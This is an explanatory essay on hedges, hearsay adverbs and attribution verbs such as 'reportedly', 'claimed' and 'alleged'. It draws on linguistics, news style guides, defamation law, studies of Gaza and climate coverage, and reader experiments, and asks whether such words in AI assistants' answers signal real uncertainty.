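# Attribution verbs and hedging words in AI assistants: do they signal real uncertainty?

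## What do "reportedly", "claims" and "may" say about a statement?

Writers can make a statement without fully committing to it by using verbs like "may", adverbs like "probably" and "reportedly", or verbs like "said", "claimed" and "admitted", which attribute the statement to someone else. Linguists have studied these devices since the early 1970s, mostly under the name of hedging, and newsrooms have rules about them. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use them too, and readers who see "reportedly" in an answer will tend to take it as a sign of doubt. Whether they are right depends first on what these words mean.

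Take one sentence about an invented chemical plant.

| Version | What the writer vouches for |
|---|---|
| The plant dumped solvent in the river. | That it happened |
| The plant may have dumped solvent in the river. | That nothing the writer knows rules it out |
| The ministry said the plant dumped solvent in the river. | That the ministry said so |
| The ministry claimed the plant dumped solvent in the river. | That the ministry said so, with a hint that the writer is keeping a distance |
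| The plant reportedly dumped solvent in the river. | That somebody has reported it |
| The plant allegedly dumped solvent in the river. | That somebody has accused the plant of it |

"May" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to the truth of a statement. "Said" and "claimed" are attribution verbs, which assign a statement to a source. "Reportedly" and "allegedly" are hearsay adverbs, which mark a statement as coming from others, often without naming them.

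Suppose an inspection later shows that the plant dumped nothing. The plain version was false, but all the others can still be true, because the evidence at the time did leave dumping open, the ministry did make the statement, and the reports and accusations did exist. Now suppose the plant did dump solvent but the ministry never said so. "The ministry said" and "the ministry claimed" are then both false, although the dumping is real. An attributed statement can therefore be wrong in two ways: the source may not have said it, and what it reports may be false. A writer can commit fully to the source having said something without committing at all to its being true.

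*Assessing the Verifiability of Attributions in News Text* (Newell, Schang and colleagues, 2017) measured how easily a reader could check that a source said what was attributed to it. Crowdworkers saw pairs of attributions from *Wall Street Journal* articles and chose the one that would be easier to confirm or deny. After about 140,000 comparisons of 2,100 attributions, most scored near 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a long tail of ones that looked hard to check. One example contrasts a named chief executive, quoted from a press release, with "a source close to the issue" who "hinted" at something. The score doesn't measure whether the executive was telling the truth. A bare "reportedly" would score low by the same standard, since the reader doesn't know whom to ask.

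### Vague content and weak backing

*Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973) brought the term "hedge" into linguistics for words whose "job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". The paper treats category membership as a matter of degree, so a penguin is less of a bird than a robin is. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is therefore close to true, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false. Lakoff modelled this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1 (a man of 5'11" might be tall to degree 0.8). "Sort of" raises low and middle values but lowers high ones, because somebody who is really tall is not sort of tall. The paper lists about sixty hedges, including intensifiers such as "very", but not "may", "reportedly" or "allegedly". The entries closest to attribution are "self-styled" and "he calls himself a ...".

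*On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982), a study of doctors in a paediatric intensive-care unit, distinguishes hedges that change the content of a statement, called approximators, from hedges that change how it is backed, called shields. The survey *Hedging* illustrates the difference with two statements a doctor might make. In "his feet were sort of blue", the hedge changes the description of the feet, while in "I think his feet were blue", it leaves the description alone and weakens the doctor's backing for it. Speakers use plausibility shields, such as "I think" or "probably", to show weaker backing of their own, and attribution shields, such as "according to the night nurse", to make someone else responsible for backing the statement.

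The linguist John Skelton objected that the division "seems to be sustainable only in the abstract", a line that *Hedging* quotes with approval. He has a point, since people often say "sort of blue" because they aren't sure what they saw. But the distinction is still useful when reading an assistant's answers, because "roughly 300 people attended" can be a completely confident statement about an approximate number.

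What does it mean to weaken the backing? According to van Elswyk, in *Hedging in discourse*, a speaker who makes a plain statement signals knowledge of it, and a hedge suspends that signal. One test is to put "I don't know" in front. Asked which houseplant wilted, a speaker can't comfortably reply "I don't know, but the monstera wilted", whereas "I don't know, but I think the monstera wilted" is fine. Another test is the challenge "How do you know?", which is fair after a plain statement and odd after "I think". (Philosophers dispute whether these patterns really show that plain statements signal knowledge. The contrast between the plain and hedged versions is enough for present purposes.)

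Attribution leaves the speaker's own position open. "Theresa said the monstera wilted" also passes the "I don't know" test, but the speaker can add "and she is right", and then no hedge remains. When the speaker doesn't give a position, listeners typically assume that the speaker is no surer than the source appears to be.

The same word can also hedge in one conversation and not in another. "Yes, it might have" is a complete and unhedged answer to "Might the monstera have wilted?", because the question was about possibility. Similarly, a manufacturer can write "this medicine may cause headaches" in a leaflet while being entirely sure that some patients get them. *Hedging* even denies that any expression is a hedge in itself, or that a clear-cut list of hedges is possible. The number of times an assistant uses "may" in its answers is therefore an unreliable measure of its doubt.

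### "Know", "admit", "say", "claim"

Attribution verbs differ in whether the writer takes the reported statement for granted. "The ministry knows that the plant dumped solvent" commits the writer both to the dumping and to the ministry's knowledge of it. Linguists call such verbs factive. As van Elswyk points out, "Theresa knows the monstera wilted" can't be a hedge, because the speaker has presupposed that the monstera wilted. "Say" and "claim" are non-factive, so a writer can use either while believing the statement, doubting it or having no view.

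"Admit" is harder to classify. In ordinary news prose, "the company admitted that it dumped solvent" reads as though the dumping were established, so the verb behaves like a factive. But a writer can say without contradiction that a prisoner admitted under pressure to a theft he never committed, whereas "He knew that he had stolen it, but he hadn't" is contradictory. "Admit" more dependably implies that the statement was unwelcome to the person making it, which may be a reason to believe it.

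An assistant that changes "said" to "admitted" makes the statement sound more like fact, and one that changes it to "claimed" makes it sound more doubtful, even though neither has any new evidence. An assistant can also drop the verb altogether when it summarises or retells a text, turning "X said that p" into plain "p", which is called attribution loss.

A hedge in reported speech can come from the source or the writer. In "the ministry said the plant may have dumped solvent", the "may" is most naturally the ministry's. With hearsay adverbs such as "allegedly", it is harder to tell. *When English complement clauses meet evidential adverbs* discusses a 2018 news sentence in which a former Miramax production assistant told the *Times* that Harvey Weinstein allegedly "prodded her for massages at hotels". She was describing her own experience, and the writer added "allegedly" outside the quotation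 marks. Without those marks, a reader could easily think that she was unsure.

### Hearsay can be certain

How someone knows something is separate from how sure they are of it. *Epistemological positioning and evidentiality* distinguishes the basis of knowledge (seen, inferred, heard) from its certainty. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, use a similar scheme from the linguist Kasper Boye, which separates the type of evidence (direct, inferred or reported) from the degree of support (full, partial or neutral). Any type of evidence can go with any degree of support. For example, a witness can see a face in fog and be unsure whose it was, while hardly anybody doubts their own date of birth, which everybody knows by hearsay.

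Many languages have grammatical markers for the source of information, and AnderBois (2014), in *On the exceptional status of reportative evidentials*, uses them to argue that hearsay markers do not encode weak evidence. Hearsay is sometimes the best evidence available. Maribel's own report, for example, is better evidence of whether she wants to go to São Paulo this summer than watching her would be. Speakers can also deny what they have just reported. A speaker of Cuzco Quechua can state, with the hearsay marker, that "they" leave the speaker a lot of money, and then add that this isn't true and they leave not one cent. AnderBois collects denials of this kind from more than 20 languages. If the weakness of hearsay explained them, markers for guesses and inferences should allow them too, but they don't. "The keys are possibly in my backpack, but they are not there" is as unacceptable in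 Quechua as in English. AnderBois's explanation is that a hearsay marker introduces a second person, and listeners can attribute the statement to that person's point of view.

Pancheva and Rudin describe an emerging consensus among one group of theories that a speaker who uses a hearsay marker is committed to there being a report of some claim p, but not to p itself. The marker is therefore compatible with p being certain, doubtful or false. But Faller adds that speakers of Cuzco Quechua often use the marker and still intend p as the answer to the question at hand. English speakers do this too. Someone who says "reportedly, yes" when asked whether the minister has resigned is answering the question without personally guaranteeing the answer.

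"Reportedly" is not always neutral in English. A Quechua speaker who leaves out the hearsay marker suggests first-hand knowledge, so using it is partly routine. An English writer could have left the adverb out, so a reader may reasonably wonder why it is there. Rozumko (2019), in *Between acknowledgement and countering*, finds that writers use "reportedly" both neutrally and to distance themselves, while they use "allegedly" to counter what somebody else has claimed. Wiemer and Socka (2017), in *How much does pragmatics help to contrast the meaning of hearsay adverbs?*, try to separate what is built into Polish and German hearsay adverbs from what the context supplies. The balance between neutral reporting and doubt varies between languages. Mortelmans, in *How do rumours and reportative evidentiality match?*, writes that the French conditional, a verb form used for unconfirmed reports, often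 comes with an element of denial. An assistant that translates it as "reportedly" could lose some of the original doubt, even if it translates every word correctly.

### Four reasons to hedge

Van Elswyk notes in *Hedged testimony* that people hedge often, about once every fifteen seconds in some settings where researchers have counted. People hedge for different reasons, at least four of which matter for AI assistants.

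Writers sometimes hedge because the public evidence is weak. The morning after a factory fire, when nobody knows the cause, "the fire may have started in the boiler room" is the most that anyone should write. At other times the evidence is strong, but the writer hasn't seen it. If investigators published their findings last week, the same sentence still describes what the writer knows, but it poorly reflects what is publicly known.

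A third reason is disagreement about values. In "Eating meat may be wrong", the writer uses "may" to leave room for people who weigh animals' interests differently, not to signal missing evidence. This is often reasonable, but writers can become just as cautious about related factual questions, such as how much pain fish feel or how much methane cattle emit. One result can be false balance, where a writer presents two positions as equally supported although the evidence favours one.

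The last reason is protection from blame. *Hedging* mentions the fear of being proved wrong later, because a speaker who was vague can always reply that the claim was only tentative. Van Elswyk describes a speaker who gets a political question from somebody known to bristle at liberal-sounding answers. The speaker knows the answer but says "I think" to avoid a quarrel. The reply is strictly true, since a person who knows something also thinks it, and this kind of hedging is very hard to detect. But it gives the listener grounds only for a weaker belief than the speaker could have supported.

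van Elswyk doubts that self-protection can be what hedging is *for*. If hedges did nothing except shield speakers, listeners would gain nothing from them and would have no reason to respond as speakers want; the practice survives because hedges warn listeners of a real risk. This seems right about the language as a whole. It also explains why defensive hedging works so well in the individual case, because the listener can't distinguish it from an honest warning.

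### Terms for measuring an assistant's hedges

Developers first train an assistant's language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, including news. They then train it further on example answers and on ratings that people or other models give its answers. The training data end at a cutoff date, and the model has little or no information about later events unless it can look them up.

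It seems unlikely that AI assistants in late 2026 hedge oddly because they never learned what words like "may" mean. Li and colleagues tested eight models on short stories, such as one about a toy hidden in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "has to be" in the third; if it rules out only one, the toy "may be" in either of the others. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) picked the right expression 51 to 72 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Those with 70 to 72 billion did so 80 to 95 percent of the time. All eight models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

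There are two standards for judging whether an assistant uses hedging words at the right moments. Calibration compares expressed confidence with the truth. If an assistant is calibrated, about ninety of every hundred statements it marks "90 percent sure" are true. Faithful uncertainty compares the wording of an assertion with the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how sure the model is of it. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic confidence by asking the same question many times and measuring how rarely the other answers contradict the assertion. They score decisiveness, how certain the assertion sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1 on its wording alone. An answer is faithful when the two match. A model that flatly states the same wrong date every time is faithful, even though its answer is wrong. A model that names a different city on each attempt but writes "it was definitely Lyon" is unfaithful,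 even if Lyon is correct.

Topic sensitivity is how politically, legally, morally or emotionally charged a subject is. Raters have to judge it separately from the strength of the evidence, because the two can differ widely. The Holocaust is among the most charged subjects even though it is one of the best-documented events in history, while the detailed structure of the Earth's inner core is poorly understood but rarely upsets anyone. An assistant whose hedges followed the evidence would therefore hedge more about the inner core than about the Holocaust.

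## When do journalists write "said", "claimed", "alleged" and "reportedly"?

News organisations' style guides are stricter about these words than everyday news copy suggests. Reuters tells reporters in the 2008 edition of its handbook that "say" is usually the best verb for reporting a statement, because the alternatives can reveal what the writer thinks of it.

| Verb | What the agency warns about |
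|---|---|
| claimed, alleged, maintained | May imply that the agency doesn't believe the statement |
| noted, pointed out, recalled, emphasised | Suggest that the agency does believe it |
| admitted, conceded | Imply guilt, an earlier mistake or something previously concealed |
| refuted | Means "disproved", so it is wrong for a simple denial |
| announced | Fits only people with the authority to announce something |

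Journalism teachers give much the same advice. A textbook from Oxford University Press calls "claimed" and "admitted" especially troublesome, because "claimed" casts doubt and "admitted" implies a confession. It recommends "said", however often the word has to be repeated. Jerz adds in *Journalists Verify Claims* that "explained" has the opposite problem to "claimed", because it confers trust. The textbook also advises reporters against "believes", "hopes" and "feels", because they know only what a source told them. An assistant that changes "the minister said taxes would fall" to "the minister believes taxes will fall" is asserting a belief that nobody reported.

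Reuters makes an exception for "claimed" when a guerrilla group claims responsibility for an attack, though reporters may not write that the group claimed credit. "Claimed responsibility" is a fixed expression that carries little of the doubt in "the ministry claimed". Anyone who measures doubt by counting "claimed" will count these cases too.

All of this is editors' and teachers' judgement about how the verbs come across. Experiments on readers are a separate matter.

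### When a fact needs a source

The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, requires its journalists to attribute any disputable fact that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves. They should name the source and put the attribution in the same sentence as the fact.

So an AP reporter can state a fact without attribution if nobody could reasonably dispute it or if AP established it. A reporter who watches a bridge collapse can write "the bridge collapsed". A colleague in another city who has only a phone call from the mayor should write "the bridge collapsed, the mayor said", even if the colleague has no doubts about the mayor's account, because the attribution shows how AP got the information.

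Whether a claim is "disputable" can depend on how controversial it is as well as on the evidence. Reuters requires reporters to give the source of a crowd estimate if the number is at all controversial. An estimate of the crowd at a street festival might therefore appear without a source, while an equally good estimate of the crowd at a political demonstration needs one. This is sensible, because readers will want to know whether the police or the organisers did the counting. But it means that even reporters who follow the rule will attribute some estimates because of the topic, not because the evidence is weaker.

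Reuters lists "reportedly" as journalese, meaning headline shorthand used in the text of stories, and tells reporters not to use "allegedly" at all. Neither word identifies a source. The Reuters handbook advises reporters to be explicit about what they don't know and to say when access is restricted. Instead of "forty people reportedly died", a reporter could write "the hospital's director said forty people had died, but reporters could not reach the hospital", so that readers know who gave the figure and what check is missing.

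The Associated Press accepts anonymous sources only for information, never for opinion or speculation, and routinely wants more than one independent source. Reporters should describe each source as specifically as they can and, where relevant, explain their motive for talking. "A senior official in the agency" doesn't name the source, but it gives the reader more information than "reportedly" does.

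Some phrases that sound like hedges have little to do with doubt. Press Gazette's *BBC News staff told to stop using 'BBC understands' phrase* reports an email in which Allen, the BBC's head of output, objected to that phrase. A BBC producer had explained it as a label for something BBC journalists had found out for themselves, typically before competitors. It marked an exclusive, although it could also hide the fact that a rival had published first. Allen argued that the BBC either knows a story is true and should report it, or is unsure and should wait. That seems right about "BBC understands", which names no source and doesn't specify what is unconfirmed. As a general rule it would be too strict, because much news consists of statements that matter now but that nobody can check until later, and attribution exists so that journalists can report them.

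### "Alleged" belongs to the time before a verdict

In crime reporting, "alleged" means that someone has made an accusation and no court has decided it yet. The word still applies after an arrest or charge, until the trial ends. After a conviction, "the alleged robber" becomes "the convicted robber". After an acquittal, the story should say that the court acquitted the defendant.

This makes "alleged" a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Newspapers call a suspect an alleged robber until the verdict, even if six cameras filmed him robbing the bank, and they drop "alleged" after a conviction, even one based on a single shaky identification. When an assistant writes "alleged" about a crime that ended in a conviction years ago, the word is out of date, whatever the assistant's reason.

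According to the AP Stylebook, as quoted by the journalism institute Poynter, writers should use "alleged" with great care, avoid any suggestion that they are making the allegation themselves, and specify its source. In a criminal case, the source should be an arrest record, an indictment or a statement by a public official connected with the case. "Police allegedly found a knife" doesn't follow this guidance, because it doesn't identify the accuser and seems to accuse the police.

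The noun that "alleged" modifies also matters. The Columbia Journalism Review distinguishes "suspected", which means that someone views a person with suspicion, from "alleged", which means that someone has declared something without proof. On this reading, "an alleged thief" comes close to asserting guilt, which is some reason not to apply the adjective to people. "Alleged theft" is better if it's unclear whether a theft took place, but if the safe is open and empty, the only question may be who did it. Poynter raises the opposite problem with "alleged victim", which casts doubt on the person. It concedes that legally nobody is the victim of a crime until the prosecution proves one, but it sees no reason for that doubt and prefers "accuser".

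Reporters often use "alleged", although their own guides are wary of it. Reuters warns its staff that putting the word in front of a defamatory statement gives no immunity. Ravid, in *Why Do Journalists Use Words Like 'Claimed' and 'Alleged'?*, gives the popular explanation for the habit, which is that such words prevent libel suits.

Under English law, a publisher who repeats somebody else's defamatory remark is as liable as the person who first made it. Reuters applies the principles of English law worldwide because they are stricter than those of many other countries. A person suing has to show that the words were defamatory, that they identified that person, and that someone published them. The court then presumes the statement is false until the publisher proves it is substantially true. A publisher who reports that a neighbour called a man a thief therefore has to prove the theft, not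 just that the neighbour made the accusation.

The sentence "the neighbour said he was a thief" is true if the neighbour said it, but a journalist who publishes it can still lose a defamation case.

A publisher's legal protection usually comes from the setting in which someone made the accusation. A fair and accurate report of what a prosecutor told a court or a member said in parliament has legal privilege, even if the accusation later turns out to be false. "The prosecutor told the court that he took the money" is therefore much safer than "he allegedly took the money", and more informative.

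Cautious wording still has some legal value. In a 1999 case, the leading judge suggested ten factors for deciding whether to protect a story in the public interest. They included the source, the steps taken to verify the information, whether the reporter sought the accused person's side, and the article's tone, such as whether it adopted the allegation as fact or called for an investigation. The Defamation Act 2013 has since replaced that defence in England and Wales with a statutory one. British newsrooms also have to avoid contempt of court. A publisher who creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to a trial is guilty whatever the intention, and Reuters lists assuming the guilt of the accused among the main dangers. A British reporter may therefore have to treat guilt as an open question even when everybody in the newsroom thinks it's obvious. In the United States, the First Amendment's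 protection of speech outweighs the concern about prejudicing a trial, so the same evidence can produce different wording in the two countries.

### Casualty figures from Gaza

How far does published news follow these rules? *Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025) examined 14,280 articles about Israel and Gaza from the *New York Times*, the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera English, published in the first year of the war that began on 7 October 2023.

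A language model did the coding. It extracted every figure for civilians harmed, such as "100 civilians were killed in that strike", and recorded whether the sentence cited a source. It then looked for phrases that implied scepticism about the source, such as "the Hamas-run health ministry", or about the number itself, such as "reportedly", "allegedly" and "claim".

| Outlet | Articles | Victim numbers with doubt-casting phrases | Per 100 articles |
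|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 2,058 | 951 | 46 |
| CNN | 2,543 | 176 | 7 |
| *New York Times* | 5,829 | 166 | 3 |
| Al Jazeera English | 3,850 | 93 | 2 |

(The last column is simple division. One article can contain several such numbers.)

Of the BBC's 951 cases, 98 percent concerned Palestinian victims. At all three Western outlets, 2 percent or less of the doubt-casting phrases were about Israeli casualty figures. The larger number of Palestinian figures can't explain this, because more than a third of the casualty figures these outlets printed were Israeli. The model found no phrase that cast doubt on an Israeli source, even with a second prompt designed to find one.

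The main counts depend heavily on the decision to code labels on Palestinian sources, like "Hamas-run", as casting doubt. These labels made up between 77 and 89 percent of the doubt-casting phrases in the Western outlets, so someone who regards "Hamas-run" as a plain description of who runs the ministry will set most of the count aside. "Reportedly", "allegedly", "claim" and similar words make up only about a tenth to a fifth of it. At the *New York Times*, that is perhaps forty cases at most, in nearly 6,000 articles. The asymmetry remains in this smaller group, but most of the 951 phrases counted are source labels.

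There is a good case for the labels. Hamas was a party to the war, and an unfamiliar reader can't tell from "the Gaza health ministry" who controls it, but more or less can from "the Israeli health ministry". International reporters could enter Gaza only on occasional visits under Israeli military control, so their newsrooms couldn't count the dead themselves. The Associated Press requires attribution in that situation. In June 2024 CNN told readers that it had no way of verifying the casualty numbers from Palestinian officials. AlShebli and colleagues cite this as an example of scepticism, but a reporter following the Reuters handbook would also write it.

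AlShebli and colleagues accept part of this. They say doubt about Palestinian sources is justified because victims are hard to count in wartime, and they note that the authorities in Gaza often corrected their figures. But they reply that Israeli officials also revised their figures, for up to six months, and journalists did not use similar language about them. They add that independent researchers, international institutions and humanitarian organisations arrived at similar or identical totals for Palestinian deaths.

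The point about revisions is a fair objection to one-sided treatment, but it doesn't address access, since foreign reporters could visit the places in Israel that Hamas had attacked. The point about independent totals seems stronger to the extent that the confirmation was available when the articles appeared. A label that is reasonable in the first week, when nobody outside the ministry has a count, should become less common as other people's counts come in. The study didn't test this by comparing phrases before and after each confirmation, and it didn't try to verify the figures. It can show that the outlets treated the two sides' numbers differently, but not how much doubt was justified about each number.

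Two of its results do suggest that something other than the evidence affected the wording. One is the gap in doubt-casting phrases between the BBC and the *New York Times*, which faced the same ministry and the same closed border. House style is the obvious explanation. The researchers selected BBC articles partly by words in the headline and other outlets' articles by subject tags, so the BBC sample may contain more reports of fighting, and hence more casualty numbers. But that can't explain the whole gap, because even if every BBC article in the sample had contained a Palestinian victim number, the BBC would have had about 45 doubt-casting phrases per hundred such articles, compared with about 6 for the *New York Times*.

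The other result comes from a follow-up on the Gaza wars of 2008, 2012 and 2014. Both kinds of doubt-casting phrase were rare before 2023, when they rose steeply, especially at the BBC. Hamas already governed Gaza during all three earlier wars, so its control of the ministry can't by itself explain the rise. Access, the scale of the killing and the political climate also differed between the wars, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

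The paper goes further when it refers to "strategies aimed at planting seeds of doubt", which suggests intent. Elsewhere it says that "bias" implies no intent, and phrase counts can't reveal a motive.

The figures on sourcing are perhaps more useful because they can be compared with a definite rule. The BBC gave a source for only 16.9 percent of Israeli victim numbers and about three times that share of Palestinian ones. The two American outlets cited sources nearly twice as often for Palestinian numbers, while Al Jazeera English treated the two sides almost equally. Under AP's standard, a newsroom that hadn't confirmed either side's numbers should attribute both, so it would need to cite more sources for Israeli numbers and could keep those it cites for Palestinian ones.

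### The same science with different verbs

In coverage of Gaza, the evidence, the source and the politics all varied together. Climate change is a cleaner test, because scientists agree almost unanimously that people are warming the planet. If journalists chose verbs based on the evidence, left-wing and right-wing American outlets would report that conclusion in much the same way.

In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) studied 56,000 articles published by 63 American news sources between 2000 and April 2020. They used software to split sentences such as "scientists claim that warming is serious" into a source, a verb and an opinion, which gave them about 500,000 opinions. Crowdworkers judged whether each of about 2,000 opinions agreed that global warming is a serious concern, and a classifier trained on those judgements sorted the rest. It labelled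 75 percent of held-out examples correctly, about as well as a typical person.

Finally, the researchers used word lists they had drawn up in advance to examine which verbs introduced which opinions. Verbs like "know", "understand" and "point out" counted as affirming, and verbs like "claim", "argue" and "insist" as doubting. Left-leaning outlets tended to introduce the view that warming is serious with affirming verbs, and right-leaning outlets with doubting ones. For opinions that played down warming, the pattern reversed. Both sides used largely the same verbs but applied them to different people. Both affirmed their own view more than they cast doubt on the other, but right-leaning outlets cast doubt on their opponents more often than left-leaning ones did.

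"Admit" and "concede" made the writer's own view sound like an opponent's confession. The researchers checked about 4,300 opinions attributed to well-known climate activists and sceptics, and more than a third, on both sides, contradicted the person's or organisation's public position. Left-leaning outlets wrote that Exxon "knew" burning fossil fuels would cause a climate crisis. Right-leaning ones wrote that Al Gore "admits" carbon dioxide causes only about 40 percent of the warming, or that NASA "concedes" its temperature data are unreliable. Some of these attributions may be accurate, since a company can know privately what it denies in public, and some of the mismatches must be classifier errors. Still, the pattern shows why style guides tell reporters to write "said".

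The study has limits as a test of newsroom practice. The articles included opinion pieces, where writers can take sides, and the researchers used an outlet's political leaning as a stand-in for its view of climate science. They also decided beforehand that "claim" expresses doubt, and then found whose statements it was used to report. However, removing newswire articles barely changed the results for individual verbs, so the pattern doesn't come from a few agency stories that many outlets reprinted.

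In *You're Not Gonna Believe This*, Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2025) compared news articles about the same event. They used 476,000 articles from the CNN and Fox News websites, published between February 2020 and June 2022 and between September 2023 and June 2025. They matched articles from the same day by the similarity of their headlines. In a check of 100 closely matched pairs, every pair covered the same story. A language model then marked each factual statement and any source given for it.

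In the closely matched articles, CNN was more likely than Fox to give a source for a fact and to name that source. CNN relied more on officials, experts and expert documents, while Fox relied more on other news reports, direct evidence such as photographs, and word-for-word quotation. The gap was widest on politically divisive topics that depend on matters of fact, such as immigration. The researchers didn't count "claimed" or "reportedly", and their model makes a fair number of mistakes, but the result is still relevant to attribution generally. Two newsrooms covering the same event can differ in how often they tell readers where a fact came from, so an unsourced sentence may reflect an outlet's habits as much as its certainty.

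### What a model could learn from this

A language model trained on news will see "said" used neutrally an enormous number of times, and it can pick up the rule from those examples. The same articles would also teach it that "claimed" tends to go with the other side's experts, that "Hamas-run" goes with one ministry's numbers, and that "alleged" goes with crime. A model that reproduced all of this would write convincing news prose. Its doubt would depend partly on whose statement it was reporting and on which outlets it had read most. (None of these studies tested whether assistants do this, and how training might produce it is a separate question.)

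Most news articles are not updated after the day they appear. A report written on the morning of an arrest correctly uses "alleged", but the word is still there ten years after the conviction. A model given forty such reports and one short item about the verdict could easily go on writing "alleged".

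## How do readers interpret these words?

Editors expect "claimed" and "allegedly" to make readers doubt a statement, but very few experiments have tested either word. Experiments that test "reportedly" on its own are even harder to find. Researchers have learned more about "believe" and "know".

Chuey, Luo and Markman (2023) invented 15 headlines for *Epistemic language in news headlines affects readers' perceptions of objectivity*, on subjects that few people have strong views about, such as the popularity of tortoises as pets. Each participant read some headlines in which a relevant group, such as tortoise breeders, "know" something, some in which they "believe" it, and some that gave only the statement. Participants rated, on sliders from 0 to 100, how likely the statement was to be true and whether it was a matter of fact or opinion. Later versions of the study put the two questions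 to separate groups of people, and the last two used real headlines about climate change, which the researchers had edited.

| Version | People recruited | Topic | Who rated truth and fact-or-opinion | "Know" more true than "believe"? | "Know" more a matter of fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 152 | Unfamiliar | Same people | Yes (2.2) | Yes (4.9) |
| 1b | 251 | Unfamiliar | Same people | Yes (6.5) | Yes (8.5) |
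| 2a | 303 | Unfamiliar | Separate groups | No (−1.3) | Yes (10.9) |
| 2b | 501 | Unfamiliar | Separate groups | No (0.9) | Yes (15.7) |
| 3a | 405 | Particular climate effects | Separate groups | No (1.2) | Yes (6.8) |
| 3b | 401 | Climate change in general | Separate groups | Yes (3.1) | Yes (7.8) |

(The numbers in brackets are t-statistics, which divide a difference by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be chance. They show how clear a difference was, not how large. Versions 1b and 2b also used "think" and "understand", and the climate headlines used "understand" instead of "know".)

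In versions 2a and 2b, readers thought it equally likely that tortoises were getting more popular whichever verb they saw, but "believe" made the question seem more like a matter of opinion. This is odd, because the number of people buying tortoises doesn't depend on taste. Chuey and colleagues suggest that readers take both verbs to mean that the breeders think the statement is true, but that people also use "believe" and "think" for preferences, as in "I think apple pie is the best". Some participants may instead have been unsure and moved the slider towards "opinion" because they couldn't answer "nobody knows", but then the people who rated truth should also have become less sure, and in these two versions they didn't.

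A reader who sees a factual question as a matter of opinion has less reason to care about new evidence on it. A longer version of the work appeared in PNAS as *Epistemic language in news headlines shapes readers' perceptions of objectivity* (2024). Bownds (2024), in *Is it a fact?*, quotes one of its examples, in which readers saw methane levels as more a matter of opinion after reading that "scientists believe" emissions hit a record than after reading that "scientists know" it.

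Readers of the climate headlines rated statements introduced by "say" as clearly more factual than those introduced by "believe", and in version 3b as more likely to be true. In version 3a, they found the bare statements the least believable. The bare headlines omitted the source as well as the verb, so readers who trust scientists had one less reason to believe them. Attribution can therefore make a statement more believable. In an older experiment, *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories* (1998), 48 people read six online stories and rated those with quoted sources as more credible than otherwise identical stories without them.

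Soni and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Factuality Judgments in Social Media Text*, came closer to testing "claims". They collected tweets that quoted or paraphrased somebody and asked people how certain the quoted statements seemed. Verbs such as "thinks", "claims" and "admits" helped predict the answers, while the researchers found no evidence that the source, the journalist or the content made a difference. However, they compared different tweets instead of changing the verb in the same tweet. The raters also had little to go on except the wording, unlike people reading news about a politician they already distrust.

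In two online experiments, people read a news story about a 17-year-old pilot's record solo flight. Each of the three versions used one wording for all eight attributions, either "said", "told the reporter" or "told me". In one experiment, 139 students on journalism and mass communication courses rated the "told me" version as less credible, and the wording accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in their ratings. In the other, 250 adults from the general public gave the three versions almost the same average credibility ratings (5.1, 5.0 and 5.2 out of 7). Only about half of the participants could afterwards identify the wording they had read. Among the adults who had read "told me", a third identified it correctly, the rate expected from guessing.

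Neither experiment used "claimed", and nobody had a reason to dispute the story. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that ordinary readers are as sensitive to these verbs as the people who write style guides.

### "Allegedly" and the person accused

In the most direct test of "allegedly", *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence* (Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues, 2018) measured what people thought of the accused. 32 German participants saw photographs of strangers while a recorded voice described something each stranger had done. Some descriptions were neutral. Others were damning, and were either stated as fact ("He bullied his apprentice") or qualified with a marker such as "allegedly", "supposedly" or "people say". Participants heard each description six times and later judged the faces.

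| | Neutral | Bad act, stated as fact | Bad act, marked as hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likability after learning (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 1.82 | 1.84 |
| Share of judgements that were "negative" | 7% | 95% | 93% |

The markers made practically no difference. A separate group of 38 people rated the marked statements as less trustworthy, at 5.70 against 6.65 on a scale from 1 to 11, so people did understand the markers. A second experiment with 24 people gave the same result and extended it to good deeds. Participants found people who had "supposedly" done something kind about as likeable as people who had simply done it.

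The 95 and 93 percent are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants had to choose between "negative" and "neutral", and somebody who thinks a man probably bullied his apprentice will reasonably choose "negative". The likability ratings are stronger evidence because they allowed milder judgments. The markers reduced trust in the statements by about a sixth. If they had reduced dislike by the same proportion, the people described in the marked statements would have scored about a quarter of a point higher, which the measurements were precise enough to detect, but the actual difference was 0.02.

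In *People are strongly influenced by gossip even when it is explicitly untrustworthy* (Dolan, 2019), Baum points out that nobody had asked participants to consider how reliable the information was. Jurors instructed to do so might do better, but people reading the news or an assistant's answer don't get such instructions either. In a follow-up, *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020) presented headlines about strangers on the websites of well-known German news outlets. The headlines affected how participants judged these people, whether or not they trusted the outlet.

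Hedges like "allegedly" could affect how guilty readers think a suspect is. Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020), in *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, collected ratings of 1,821 short crime stories from American local news. For each story, at least five people rated how likely the suspect was to be guilty and how strongly the author believed in the suspect's guilt, and highlighted the words behind their answers. Readers tended to think the suspect was guilty, but their ratings of the author's belief clustered around the middle of the scale. Forms of "allege" were among the words they highlighted most, and such hedges were more prominent when readers explained their ratings of the author's belief than when they explained their own.

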